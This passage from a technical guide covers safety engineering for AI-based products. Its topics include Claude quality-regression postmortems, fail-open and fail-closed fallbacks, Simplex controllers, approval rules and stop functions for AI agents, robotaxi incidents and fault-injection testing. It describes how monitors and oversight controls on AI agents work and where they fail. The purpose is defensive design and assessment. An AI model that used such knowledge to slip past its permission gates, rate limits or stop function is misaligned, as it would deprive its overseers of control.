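A language-model service can also get worse while every server keeps answering. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how this happened to its model Claude in August and September 2025:

| Fault | Began | Corrected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers configured for much longer texts | 5 August | 4 September | Worse answers |
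| Engineers installed a wrong configuration on some servers | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in program code |
| New code exposed a hidden compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | 4 and 12 September, depending on the model | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out |

The wrong server configuration stayed in place for eight days and the routing fault for 30. The routing fault at first affected 0.8 percent of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic sharply increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour. Because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server, some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

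Anthropic had benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and released changes to small groups first. It gives several reasons why these checks failed. The evaluations did not capture what users were complaining about, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Their results also varied too much by chance. The three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so they looked like random variation. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's traffic change.

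An average over the whole service can easily hide such a fault. Suppose the service normally answers 80 percent of test questions correctly, but only 70 percent of those that are misrouted. If 0.8 percent of questions are misrouted, the overall score falls by 0.08 percentage points, while on a 500-question test chance alone moves it by almost 2 points from one run to the next. Testing each group of servers separately would reveal the full 10-point difference. A provider should therefore run known-answer tests on every group of servers, model version and hardware type.

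Anthropic announced more sensitive evaluations, continuous tests on the servers that customers actually use, and a test for unexpected characters before each release. The following spring, it had a similar problem in its programming product, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces this to three other changes:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning so that answers would come faster. It reversed this on 7 April after users complained.
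- On 26 March, a change meant to clear old reasoning once, after an hour's pause, began to clear it at every later step. The model became forgetful and repeated itself until the repair on 10 April.
- On 16 April, a new line in the prompt limited the length of the model's texts. Weeks of tests had shown no harm, but a broader evaluation later found a 3 percent drop, and the company removed the line on 20 April.

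The fault that cleared the model's reasoning went undetected through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. The company has since promised to run broad evaluations on every change to Claude Code's prompt. It also plans longer trial periods and gradual releases for any change that might make the model less capable.

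In both years, user complaints prompted the investigations. A provider can monitor a system by counting such complaints and comparing their timing with that of recent changes. This works for a chatbot because its users read the answers. No user reads the attacks that the hospital's filter lets through, and a patient whose alarm never sounded may be unable to complain, so the filter's provider depends much more on known-answer tests.

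## Containing the error: fallback, safe state and stop function

A monitor's alarm only protects people if the product reacts to it. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, no single reaction, including switching off, is safe for every machine. A robot arm bolted to a bench can simply stop, but a robot that is balancing, carrying a person or holding something hot may have to put its load down or back away before it stops.

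### Choosing the fallback

For each error that the safeguards must intercept, the provider can settle the fallback with three questions:

1. Can the product carry on with reduced function, and for how long?
2. If it can't, or once that time is up, which state is safe?
3. Who or what brings the product there?

A system running with reduced function needs explicit limits. Suppose grease blurs some of the warehouse vehicle's pictures, but its distance sensor still works. The maker might let the vehicle finish its current delivery, but keep it out of the packing area and limit it to 0.5 m/s, so that it can brake within 8 centimetres instead of 75. The time in this mode also needs a limit because a second fault could remove the remaining protection. If the chance of such a fault is 1 in 1,000 per hour, the risk is about 1 in 6,000 over ten minutes but 15 percent over a week.

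The safe state can depend on where the product is and what it is doing. Standing still with the brakes on is usually safe for the vehicle, but not in front of a fire exit, and a sudden stop can throw a tall load onto somebody. If a fallback could itself cause damage, Poretschkin and colleagues require the provider to show that it considered alternatives and chose the least damaging one. For example, the vehicle could brake hard when it detects a person but gently when a lens is dirty.

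Whatever brings the product to its safe state must still work after the error. If the program that applies the brakes crashes, the vehicle keeps rolling. Spring-loaded brakes, which electricity holds open, avoid this because they close by themselves when the power or the control signal fails. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that such local protection work without the network and that the task model be unable to override it.

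The provider also has to decide when normal operation may resume. The survey recommends limiting automatic retries and waiting until somebody has resolved the cause and renewed the permission to run. A vehicle that restarted by itself after every alarm could keep moving down the aisle in short drives while its lens was still greasy.

### Fail stale, fail open and fail closed

When a protective product can't read its new configuration, or its model stops working, it can follow one of three policies:

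| Policy | What the product does | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail stale | Keeps using the last configuration that worked | Protection and service both continue | The old configuration slowly goes out of date |
| Fail open | Lets everything through | Service continues | Protection is gone, perhaps without anyone noticing |
| Fail closed | Blocks everything | Protection holds, and people notice at once | Legitimate use stops, which can be dangerous in itself |

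Cloudflare now combines the three. Its systems fail stale first. If no working configuration is available, its teams have decided in advance whether reduced protection is better than no service. For example, if the bot-detection model receives an unreadable file, the system keeps the old file, and if that is missing too, it lets the traffic through.

A default value that nobody chose for this purpose can also make a product fail open or closed. In the November outage, Cloudflare's older proxy assigned bot scores of zero, which amounted to failing closed for customers who blocked bots. If the warehouse vehicle's model crashes and leaves an empty list of detections, the vehicle would fail open, because the controller would treat the aisle as clear. The software therefore needs separate values for "no person detected" and "no result from the model".

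Failing open suits a bot detector because a few hours of extra bots usually do less harm than a website that is down. It would be wrong in at least four situations:

- The product is the last barrier between a person and an injury.
- A single wrong admission does lasting harm, as when an intruder copies patient records.
- The product decides who may log in, so failing open would give everyone access.
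- An outsider can easily cause the error.

The vehicle must never fail open. If it rejects an update, it can keep using yesterday's model, threshold and calibration, provided nobody has changed the camera since. If it has no valid configuration, it must stop. An old picture is far less useful than an old configuration, because in half a second the vehicle travels 75 centimetres and a worker can step into its path.

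The hospital's traffic filter should also try its last working configuration first. If that fails too, neither "open" nor "closed" is right for the whole network. The short list of fixed rules can treat each kind of traffic differently:

| Traffic | Fallback | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms and laboratory results between registered devices | Pass | An interruption can harm a patient within minutes |
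| Staff log-ins to patient records from inside the hospital | Pass, with a second proof of identity | Doctors need to see allergies and current drugs |
| Connections from the internet to ward machines | Block | An intruder could change how the machines work |
| Remote maintenance by equipment makers | Block until an administrator approves | Most repairs can wait an hour |

Clinicians should check this list before the hospital relies on it. If a ward sends its scans to an outside specialist at night, for example, the rules need an exception for that connection. The provider must also decide whether a relay in the filter connects the two sides of the network directly or leaves them separated when the filter loses power.

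### Switching while recovery is still possible

The Simplex architecture provides a simple backup using three parts: a capable controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, credit the design to the computer scientist Lui Sha. In the vehicle, the camera model and driving software would be the capable controller, and a conventional scanner wired to the brakes would be the simple one.

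Several times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The capable controller proposes an action, such as driving on at 1.5 m/s.
2. The switch calculates where this could take the vehicle before the next check.
3. If the simple controller could still prevent a collision from there, the vehicle carries out the proposal.
4. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over and brakes.

The switching condition uses a set R of recoverable states. From every state in R, the simple controller has at least one safe action that leads to another state in R. The switch lets the capable controller act only if every state that could result is also in R.

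For a vehicle at speed v that brakes at rate a, with a time Δ between checks and a delay τ before the brakes take hold, the free distance d must satisfy:

d > v(Δ + τ) + v²/2a

With 0.1 seconds between checks and a braking delay of 0.33 seconds, the switch has to act at these distances:

| Situation | Distance |
|---|---|
| Vehicle at 1.5 m/s, dry floor, person standing still | 1.4 m |
| The same at 1 m/s | 0.8 m |
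| The same at 1.5 m/s on a wet floor that halves the braking rate | 2.1 m |
| Vehicle at 1.5 m/s, dry floor, person walking towards it at 1 m/s | 2.8 m |

The last figure adds the distance the person covers before the vehicle stops. All four figures assume that the vehicle doesn't speed up between checks.

Unlike the monitors described earlier, this switch works without detecting whether the camera model is wrong. It protects a crouching worker in the scanner's view whether the model missed him because of a bad threshold, a greasy lens or a gap in the training data. But the vehicle will sometimes brake for a pallet that the driving software was about to steer around. The protection also depends on the assumed braking rate and on the scanner, which misses a person leaning in above the beam.

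The method is harder to apply to the hospital's filter, because no formula describes how quickly a blocked connection harms a patient. The provider can still follow the same principle by letting the model block a connection only if somebody could lift the block before it did serious harm. The model could then cut off a visitor's laptop but not a bedside monitor.

### Synergistic Simplex

*Synergistic Simplex* tries to reduce unnecessary braking in self-driving cars. It builds on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, whose simple controller detects obstacles with lidar, a laser scanner. Engineers can calculate when that detector is guaranteed to work. An obstacle of height y at distance x must satisfy

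y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Distant obstacles must therefore be taller, which limits the speed at which the car can always stop in time. Perception Simplex has only one response, a full stop, and doesn't know where the lanes are. It may halt for a car parked in the next lane.

In the new design, information flows between the layers in both directions. When the simple layer rejects an action, it first sends the machine learning layer the constraint that the action violated, such as the position of an obstacle. The machine learning layer can then propose another action. The car carries out this action if it passes the check and brakes if it doesn't. Bansal and colleagues prove that the resulting action is always safe, provided that the check never approves an unsafe action and the simple layer always has a safe one available.

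In the other direction, the simple layer uses the lanes detected by the machine learning layer. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores the rest. Safety standards normally forbid a verified layer to rely on unverified information. Bansal and colleagues show that doing so preserves the original guarantee if the function that supplies the information is independent of the one under supervision, meaning neither feeds into the other, even indirectly. Lane detection and obstacle detection meet this condition. A processing step that feeds the obstacle detector does not, because a single fault in that step could both hide an obstacle from the model and mislead the simple layer.

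The guarantee covers faults in obstacle detection alone. If lane detection fails at the same time, the new design is riskier than the old one. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error by itself makes the car behave dangerously, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does so if nothing intervenes, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the simple layer. When both functions are wrong, the probability of dangerous behaviour is:

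Perception Simplex: f₁

Synergistic Simplex: f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

No simple layer: f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂

If all three values are 0.5, the results are 50, 62.5 and 75 percent.

Two functions can satisfy the independence condition even if they read the same camera image. A dirty lens could then hide both the obstacle and the lane markings. Bansal and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the sensors work and that the lanes are correct.

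The lane information was tested in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each design and situation. A missed detection was imitated by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle close by in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning only | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane information only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

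The gain in completed routes came without collisions, but successful runs took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the unprotected model. When an obstacle was in the car's own lane, both protected designs stopped and never finished. Bansal and colleagues used a different simulator to test the other link, which lets the model propose a new action. The car completed 29 of 39 runs, but the size of the gain is unclear because there is no comparison in the same simulator.

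No test combined the two links, and all the obstacles tested were stationary. The guarantee extends to obstacles that move away but not to people who cross the car's path, so it would not cover a warehouse where workers walk towards the vehicle. The vehicle's maker could still use the principle for racks and parked pallets.

### Keeping the damage small

A fallback can fail or come too late, so a provider should also limit how much a single error can affect. Cloudflare has begun running separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. One copy of Workers, its service for running customers' programs, serves only non-paying customers and receives changes first. A change that broke this copy would now affect a small percentage of those customers before the system withdrew the change.

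The filter's provider can group hospitals in the same way, but should also put neighbouring hospitals in different groups, so that ambulances have somewhere to go if one group fails. Inside a large hospital, separate filters for separate buildings would keep one crash from cutting off every ward.

Rate limits restrict how much a product can do before somebody notices. Suppose the filter's language-model assistant misreads a flood of alerts and tries to close 100 connections a minute, and staff need ten minutes to react. A limit of five a minute would reduce the number of connections closed in that time from 1,000 to 50. Poretschkin and colleagues recommend considering limits on incoming requests where large numbers of them could overload a system or, if it learns during use, change its behaviour.

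Least privilege means giving each person, program and model only the permissions its task requires. If the assistant can read firewall rules but not change them, a wrong prompt can't make it open the network. The restriction has to cover every route to an action. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that a model's refusal in text achieves nothing if the model can still start the forbidden action through code or a tool.

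### What an AI agent may do without asking

An agent, meaning a model that acts in other systems by itself, needs stricter limits on actions that nobody can undo. The survey recommends that a model submit each proposed action in a fixed format, including its target, expected effects, time limit and ways to recover. A separate program can then allow the action, restrict it, refuse it or refer it to a person. For the hospital's assistant, the rules might be:

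| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read logs and alerts | Allowed |
| Close a connection from the internet | Allowed up to five times a minute; the connection reopens after 15 minutes unless a person extends the block |
| Change a firewall rule | An administrator approves it, and the system saves the old rule first |
| Disconnect a ward machine | An administrator and the ward both approve it |
| Delete logs or erase a device | The assistant has no permission; a person has to do it |

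Designers can make some actions easier to reverse, for example by letting a block expire automatically or keeping a deleted file recoverable for 30 days. But reversing an action doesn't always undo the harm it caused. Someone can reconnect a bedside monitor in seconds, but the patient may have died while it was disconnected. The provider should therefore classify each action by the harm it could do before anyone reverses it.

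An administrator who receives 200 approval requests a day may approve them all without reading them. It is better to let the assistant take harmless actions without approval and to require it only for the few that could cause harm.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

A fallback can injure someone even if every part works as designed. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but ran her over before stopping. It then tried to pull over with her underneath.

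A Cruise taxi did not detect a woman underneath it and dragged her more than 20 feet (6 metres), according to an agreement described in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. In the agreement, Cruise accepted a $500,000 fine for leaving the dragging out of a report. The company's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, explains why the taxi moved. After a collision, the software either kept the car in place or pulled it out of traffic, depending on factors such as the point of impact. It wrongly classified this collision as a side impact and pulled over.

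Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned:

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The taxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, and reaches up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the taxi is still moving |
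| 5.8 | The software reacts to a spinning wheel and starts to slow the taxi down |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

The taxi stood still for only a twentieth of a second, so nobody could have intervened. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them as a person. Her body was holding back a wheel, and the resulting slip triggered a different fallback that ended the manoeuvre. Without that fallback, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres).

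The technical investigation found no hardware or software failure. Koopman therefore criticizes the design. The taxi was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", but the term only means a stable stop and doesn't guarantee that the risk is minimal. Koopman argues that a vehicle shouldn't move after a collision until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath, and that a short wait for remote staff would have been justified.

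Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and reported that the updated software would have kept the taxi stationary. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary test driving would be unlikely to reveal such a rare fault.

The warehouse vehicle needs the same precaution. After its bumper touches something, it should stay still until a person has looked, because reversing could injure someone whose foot is under a wheel.

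### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Koopman suspects that public criticism of robotaxis for stopping and blocking traffic influenced Cruise's design. Two years later, Waymo's robotaxis showed what can happen when vehicles do wait for help.

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and the resulting delays added to the congestion. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo stated that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and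 11 p.m., and that its vehicles wait until staff deal with their requests.

At a later conference with the commission, a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled vehicles had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one wait lasted 53 minutes. Some robotaxis also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that this is hard to resolve if the operator treats each vehicle as independent.

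Waiting for confirmation is a reasonable fallback for one vehicle at one dark intersection, and Waymo says it had worked in smaller outages. It failed when one cause made many vehicles request confirmation at once. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

Waymo eventually paused its service in the area and told the vehicles to pull over and park. It can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that vehicles don't have to request confirmation at each dark traffic light, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This removes the bottleneck but adds a message that can affect every vehicle at once. If Waymo sent it by mistake, no vehicle would request confirmation where it should, so the message needs the same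 checks as any other configuration change.

### Handing over to a person

Both cases involved remote staff, who arrived too late in one and had too much to do in the other. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* concludes that people react too slowly to many hazards involving contact, balance or collisions, so automatic protection on the machine has to deal with these. According to the paper, people still have a role in ambiguous situations, permissions and the choice of how to recover, as long as they have enough time.

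Under UN Regulation No. 157, the driver of an automated car normally has at least ten seconds to take over before the car starts to stop by itself. The warehouse vehicle would travel 15 metres in that time, and it may have to respond in under one second. A supervisor therefore can't prevent the collision, but can decide when a stopped vehicle may continue.

Overload is easy to underestimate. Suppose one supervisor looks after 50 vehicles and needs two minutes to clear an alarm. One false alarm per vehicle takes up 100 minutes of an eight-hour shift. If dust from building work makes every vehicle stop after every 20 minutes of driving, the supervisor needs 100 minutes to clear all 50 alarms, so each vehicle drives for 20 minutes and then stands still for 80. A second supervisor would cut the standstill to 30 minutes. The provider should calculate the staff needed for a day when one cause affects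 the whole fleet, and plan what the vehicles do if nobody answers.

According to the survey, the person who takes over also needs to know the current state, the hazard, the task in progress, the system's limitations, the available actions and the time left. For the vehicle, a message could read: "Vehicle 12 has stopped in aisle 4 with a dirty lens and a load of glass. It can move at walking pace or slower. Nobody is in danger." The system should record who has control and wait for the new person to accept it, because otherwise each side may expect the other to act.

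Staff have to practise as well. Koopman reports from the investigation that Cruise had a written plan for accidents, but its employees did not follow it because it was "too manually intensive". In April 2026, Cloudflare tested its emergency access with more than 200 people after finding that only a handful of employees could use it.

### The stop function

A fallback starts automatically, whereas a stop function lets a person intervene when no monitor has raised an alarm. The AI Act requires one, or a similar procedure, in many high-risk systems. For applications with a high need for protection, Poretschkin and colleagues list five properties, which they base on ISO 10218-1, a safety standard for industrial robots:

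| Property | Warehouse vehicle | Traffic filter |
|---|---|---|
| It has priority over all other functions | No command from the driving software can release the brakes | Neither the model nor an update can override it |
| It ends every hazard from the parts under the product's control | The motor stops, the brakes close and the fork holds its load | The filter lifts all blocks set by the model and ends the assistant's sessions |
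| It lets people control the hazards that the product causes | Rescuers can release the brakes by hand to free somebody | The fixed rules stay on, and administrators can close connections themselves |
| It stays active until somebody resets it | Switching the power off and on does not restart the vehicle | A reboot does not turn the model back on |
| Only an explicit confirmation resets it | A person checks the aisle and then presses a button on the vehicle | An administrator names the cause and confirms |

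The provider has to define "stop" for the filter with particular care. Shutting down the whole filter might block all the bedside alarms or let every attack through, depending on the relay. The stop button should therefore switch off only the model and leave the fixed rules running.

Poretschkin and colleagues also point out that a sudden shutdown can be risky, because a hazard may persist while the system does nothing. They want the provider to teach users what the stop function does and what its consequences may be. The provider must also justify in detail any restriction on who may use it. Any worker should be able to stop the vehicle, but in the hospital the provider could reasonably limit the stop function to administrators and the nurse in charge, since stopping the model weakens protection for everyone.

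### When an attacker triggers the fallback

Anyone who knows how a product behaves after an error may try to cause that error. An intruder gains by making the filter fail if it fails open, and someone can disrupt the hospital the same way if it fails closed. A competitor or a prankster could repeatedly stop warehouse vehicles or robotaxis without tampering with their software.

No choice of fallback removes this risk, but a provider can make an attack less rewarding. Splitting the fallback by type of traffic helps, because the filter then still blocks traffic between the internet and the ward machines if an attacker disables its model. The filter should also not move to a less protective state solely because of a signal that outsiders can influence. For example, a heavy load of incoming connections could make the filter slow new connections from the internet, but should never make it lift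 the blocks on them.

Repeated fallbacks are a warning sign. A reflective jacket may explain one stop in an aisle, but twenty stops at the same corner in an hour should be investigated. The product should stay in its more protective state until someone has found the cause, even if each alarm looks harmless on its own.

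## Testing the safeguards and judging the evidence

A fallback may go unused for years, so ordinary operation gives little evidence that it works. Testers therefore have to cause errors deliberately. They then have to convince an assessor that the results justify relying on the product. The assessor may work for a notified body, a customer or another department.

### Fault injection

In fault injection, a tester deliberately puts a fault into the product under controlled conditions and records what happens. For the warehouse vehicle, the tester might load a threshold of 0.95, install last year's model, supply an oversized configuration file or unplug the camera. The tester chooses which faults to inject from the list of worst-case outcomes.

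*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes each injected fault by five values:

F = (τ, a, d, s, h)

Here τ is the type of fault, a the condition that activates it, d its duration, s its severity and h the hazard it should cause. For the vehicle, the fault might be a wrong threshold that takes effect when a crouching dummy is 3 metres ahead and lasts until the run ends. The severity is the value 0.95, and the expected hazard is a collision. Testers should write down the hazard and the pass criterion before the run, so that they can't adjust either to fit the result.

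Each test then has five steps:

1. Run the scenario without the fault, and run it with the fault but without the safeguard, in a simulator or with a dummy.
2. Inject the fault with the safeguard on, and confirm that the fault took effect.
3. Record whether the monitor gave a signal and how long it took.
4. Record whether the product reached its safe state, how long that took and how close it came to doing harm.
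5. Remove the fault and check that the product is back in its approved configuration.

Comparison runs without safeguards matter because a faulty system often avoids harm by luck. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), a robot arm with injected faults and no monitor or protective stop left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 runs and stayed inside in the other 97. A tester who had run the arm only with its safeguards on might have credited them with keeping it inside in those 97 runs too.

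It is just as important to confirm that the injected fault took effect. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) injected faults into two robot control models on six simulated handling tasks and obtained valid evidence for 63 of the 74 possible combinations of task, model and fault type. In the vehicle, a range check might replace the injected 0.95 with 0.5 without reporting it. The vehicle would then stop for the dummy, and the tester might credit the monitor even though there was no fault for it to detect.

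### Where to put the fault

The most realistic place to inject a fault is the sensor or the settings file, because the fault then passes through the whole product. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) provides a free toolkit with 94 sensor faults, 41 of them for cameras. Each fault comes in four strengths, and the toolkit labels every picture with the fault it contains, so testers can tell exactly when a monitor should have reacted.

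Testers need to simulate damage at several levels because the right reaction depends on how severe it is. In *VALISENS* (2025), a standard accuracy score for object detection fell from 0.65 to 0.54 and then to 0.28 as the camera's condition worsened. A vehicle fails the test if it stops because of a little dust on the camera, or if it keeps driving when the camera is badly impaired.

Damaged pictures can't reproduce every failure because, as Dario and colleagues point out, some failures come from faults that no input can represent, such as a wrong threshold. Testers can also falsify the model's output, for example by deleting a person from the list of detections, or replace the final driving command. Bansal and colleagues replaced the command so that every design they compared faced the same error. The drawback is that a monitor that examines pictures or scores has no error to detect in such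 a test.

### A test plan for the vehicle

The maker of the warehouse vehicle might start with these tests, using dummies in a closed aisle:

| Fault | How the tester injects it | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold, normal route | Enter 0.95 in the settings menu | The software rejects it, keeps 0.5 and reports the attempt |
| Wrong threshold, past the range check | Write 0.95 directly into memory, with a crouching dummy ahead | The monitor signals within 0.5 seconds of the dummy coming within 2 m, and the vehicle stops without contact |
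| Old model | Install last year's version | The version check keeps the vehicle parked |
| Oversized file | Supply a configuration file ten times the normal size | The vehicle keeps its last good configuration and sends an alert |
| Dead camera | Pull the cable at 1.5 m/s | The vehicle stands still within 1.6 m |
| Frozen camera | Feed the same picture repeatedly at 1.5 m/s | The vehicle stands still within 1.6 m |
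| Greasy lens | Apply film in four strengths | The vehicle slows down or stops before the model misses its first dummy |
| Monitor left off | Turn off the monitor, then select normal driving | The vehicle refuses to drive normally |
| Crashed controller | Stop the braking program while the vehicle moves | The spring brakes close, and a restart does not release them |
| No fault | Drive a full shift with normal traffic | At most one needless stop |

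The 1.6 metres include the distance travelled during 0.2 seconds of detection and 0.33 seconds for the controller and brakes, plus 0.75 metres for braking. One pass per row shows only that the safeguard can work. The number of repetitions the maker needs depends on the reliability it wants to claim.

The choice of test objects also affects the result. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026), a panel tested cameras with objects representing a standing and a squatting five-year-old, a hiking pole and the leg of a charcoal grill. The cameras detected most of them, but one missed the grill leg. The panel also found that a robot moved faster under remote control than by itself, and at that higher speed it hit with more than the acceptable force. The vehicle's maker should therefore repeat the tests in every driving mode.

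For *FactoryBench* (2026), researchers set up faults on real industrial robots. A rigid plastic block in the robot's path consistently triggered a safety stop, while a cardboard box might or might not trigger one. A bumper test with a steel post is therefore weak evidence of how a vehicle will react to a person's leg.

Testers should try the hospital's traffic filter on a copy of the network with simulated bedside monitors, because a fault injected into the live network could silence a real alarm.

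### What published tests have found

The most detailed results come from self-driving cars. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) injected sensor faults into Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's driving software, which combines cameras with a laser scanner. They ran each simulated scenario with and without the fault, and counted only violations that occurred in the run with the fault and not in the other. Violations included collisions, traffic offences, blocking other road users and failing to arrive. They used 100 scenarios per fault and repeated the experiment ten times.

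| Injected fault | Average violations per 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Camera: mist on the lens | 0.2 |
| Camera: moved out of position | 0.6 |
| Camera: overexposure | 28.1 |
| Camera: broken lens | 34.2 |
| Laser scanner: some beams lost | 60.8 |
| Laser scanner: strong light | 65.7 |
| Laser scanner: moved out of position | 90.6 |

The redundancy was mostly one-sided, since the scanner could make up for a displaced camera but not vice versa. Strong light was especially dangerous when it disturbed both sensors at once, a common-cause failure. When the team repeated the tests with a real vehicle, they reproduced more than 60 percent of the violations. Simulation is thus good at finding faults worth testing, but it can't replace physical tests.

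In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues falsified the list of objects that a simulated car receives from its perception system. They ran 18,356 crossings of an intersection without traffic lights, about half of them with a fault. Missed detections multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, and phantom objects multiplied them by 2.2. A delay of 20 simulation steps had no significant effect, but a delay of 40 tripled the odds.

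Shifting the positions of objects did not significantly increase collisions, but it cut the average closest distance to another vehicle by 1.5 metres, from 8.6 metres. A tester who counted only collisions would have missed this. Faults affecting the first car in the cross traffic multiplied the odds of a collision by six, whereas faults affecting the third car reduced the odds to a quarter. Nascimento and colleagues attribute this difference to the timing of the traffic. A vehicle maker who always places the dummy in the same spot could be misled in the same way.

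An alarm can also be correct but come too late to be useful. *RESCUE* (2026) tested whether stopping a robot when its monitor raised an alarm would still have helped. When the robot carried on regardless of alarms, every monitor raised its alarm after the last recoverable moment in more than half of the runs where researchers could determine both the alarm time and that moment. One monitor tuned to a 5 percent false-alarm rate had a rate of 26.5 percent on new data. Testers should therefore measure false alarms on data not used to tune the monitor.

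Completing a task is poor evidence of safety. In the EAST experiments, 82 valid runs finished the task despite a safety violation. AI agents can also miss faults in their tools. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) made two agents' tools return wrong results, modelled on real incidents, without any error message. The monitors detected 35 of 76 faults for one agent and 34 of 75 for the other at the tool where the faults occurred. A comparable test for the hospital's language-model assistant would make a log-reading tool return yesterday's log.

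### Three tests from the assessment catalogue

Poretschkin and colleagues require three kinds of test for functional safety. One, S-R-FS-ME-09, covers errors after which the product should keep performing a basic function. Another, S-R-FS-ME-11, covers errors that should lead to a safe state, including cases where the product must move from reduced operation to a stop. In both, testers must trigger the detection mechanisms inside and around the model, and produce harmful model outputs for the surrounding software to intercept.

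S-R-FS-ME-13 requires a real-world test of the installed product's safety functions, and the links between them, before the product goes into operation. Testers present every relevant trigger, and the product has to detect each one and respond correctly. The provider must document the results and justify the choice of scenarios. For the vehicle, this means a test in the customer's warehouse, with that warehouse's floor, lighting and reflective jackets.

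Tests will have the same blind spots as the people who design them. The National Academies recommend a separate test team that sets its own data requirements and collects its own data. Even with a separate team, test results for a novelty detector hold only if the novelties the testers thought of resemble those the product will encounter, and nobody can check this before the product is in use.

### Do two safeguards fail together?

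If a provider relies on checks inside the model and checks around it, Poretschkin and colleagues want documentation that the tests "only correlate weakly with each other", so that the risk of a joint failure is manageable. They don't say how weak is weak enough, but a tester can at least measure the relationship. A simple ratio compares the observed joint failures with the number that would occur by chance:

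ratio = (joint failures × trials) / (failures of A × failures of B)

A value of 1 means that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the vehicle's maker stages 1,000 difficult encounters to test a novelty detector inside the camera system (A) and the comparison with the distance sensor (B):

| Fault class | Trials | A fails | B fails | Both fail | Expected by chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
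| Greasy lens | 500 | 50 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Dark clothing in poor light | 500 | 50 | 30 | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 5 | 4 |

Dark cloth gives the camera little contrast and reflects little of the sensor's light, so both fail to detect it. The safeguards are independent for one kind of fault and closely linked for the other, but the overall ratio of 4 hides this difference.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends reporting such a ratio for each fault class, with its statistical uncertainty. The test cases should include flaws from a source independent of the developers, and flawless cases for comparison. Because a new model can change which cases fail, testers should repeat the measurement after every model change.

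### Drills for people

Some safeguards depend on people, who also need to be tested. For example, the backup access that Cloudflare built for 18 services after its 2025 outages is useful only if staff know how to use it.

After exercises with small teams, Cloudflare held a drill for its whole engineering organisation on 7 April 2026, involving more than 200 staff. A new communications team practised informing customers during an outage. The drills teach people to use the access routes under pressure, and automation keeps those routes working.

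Cloudflare's account doesn't include how long the participants took or how many got stuck, which are the results an assessor needs. At the hospital, a drill could simulate a false block that cuts off the administrator's console at three in the morning. Observers would time how long somebody takes to notice, reach the server room and stop the model. A warehouse drill could simulate 50 vehicles stopping at once with one supervisor on duty.

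### The assurance case

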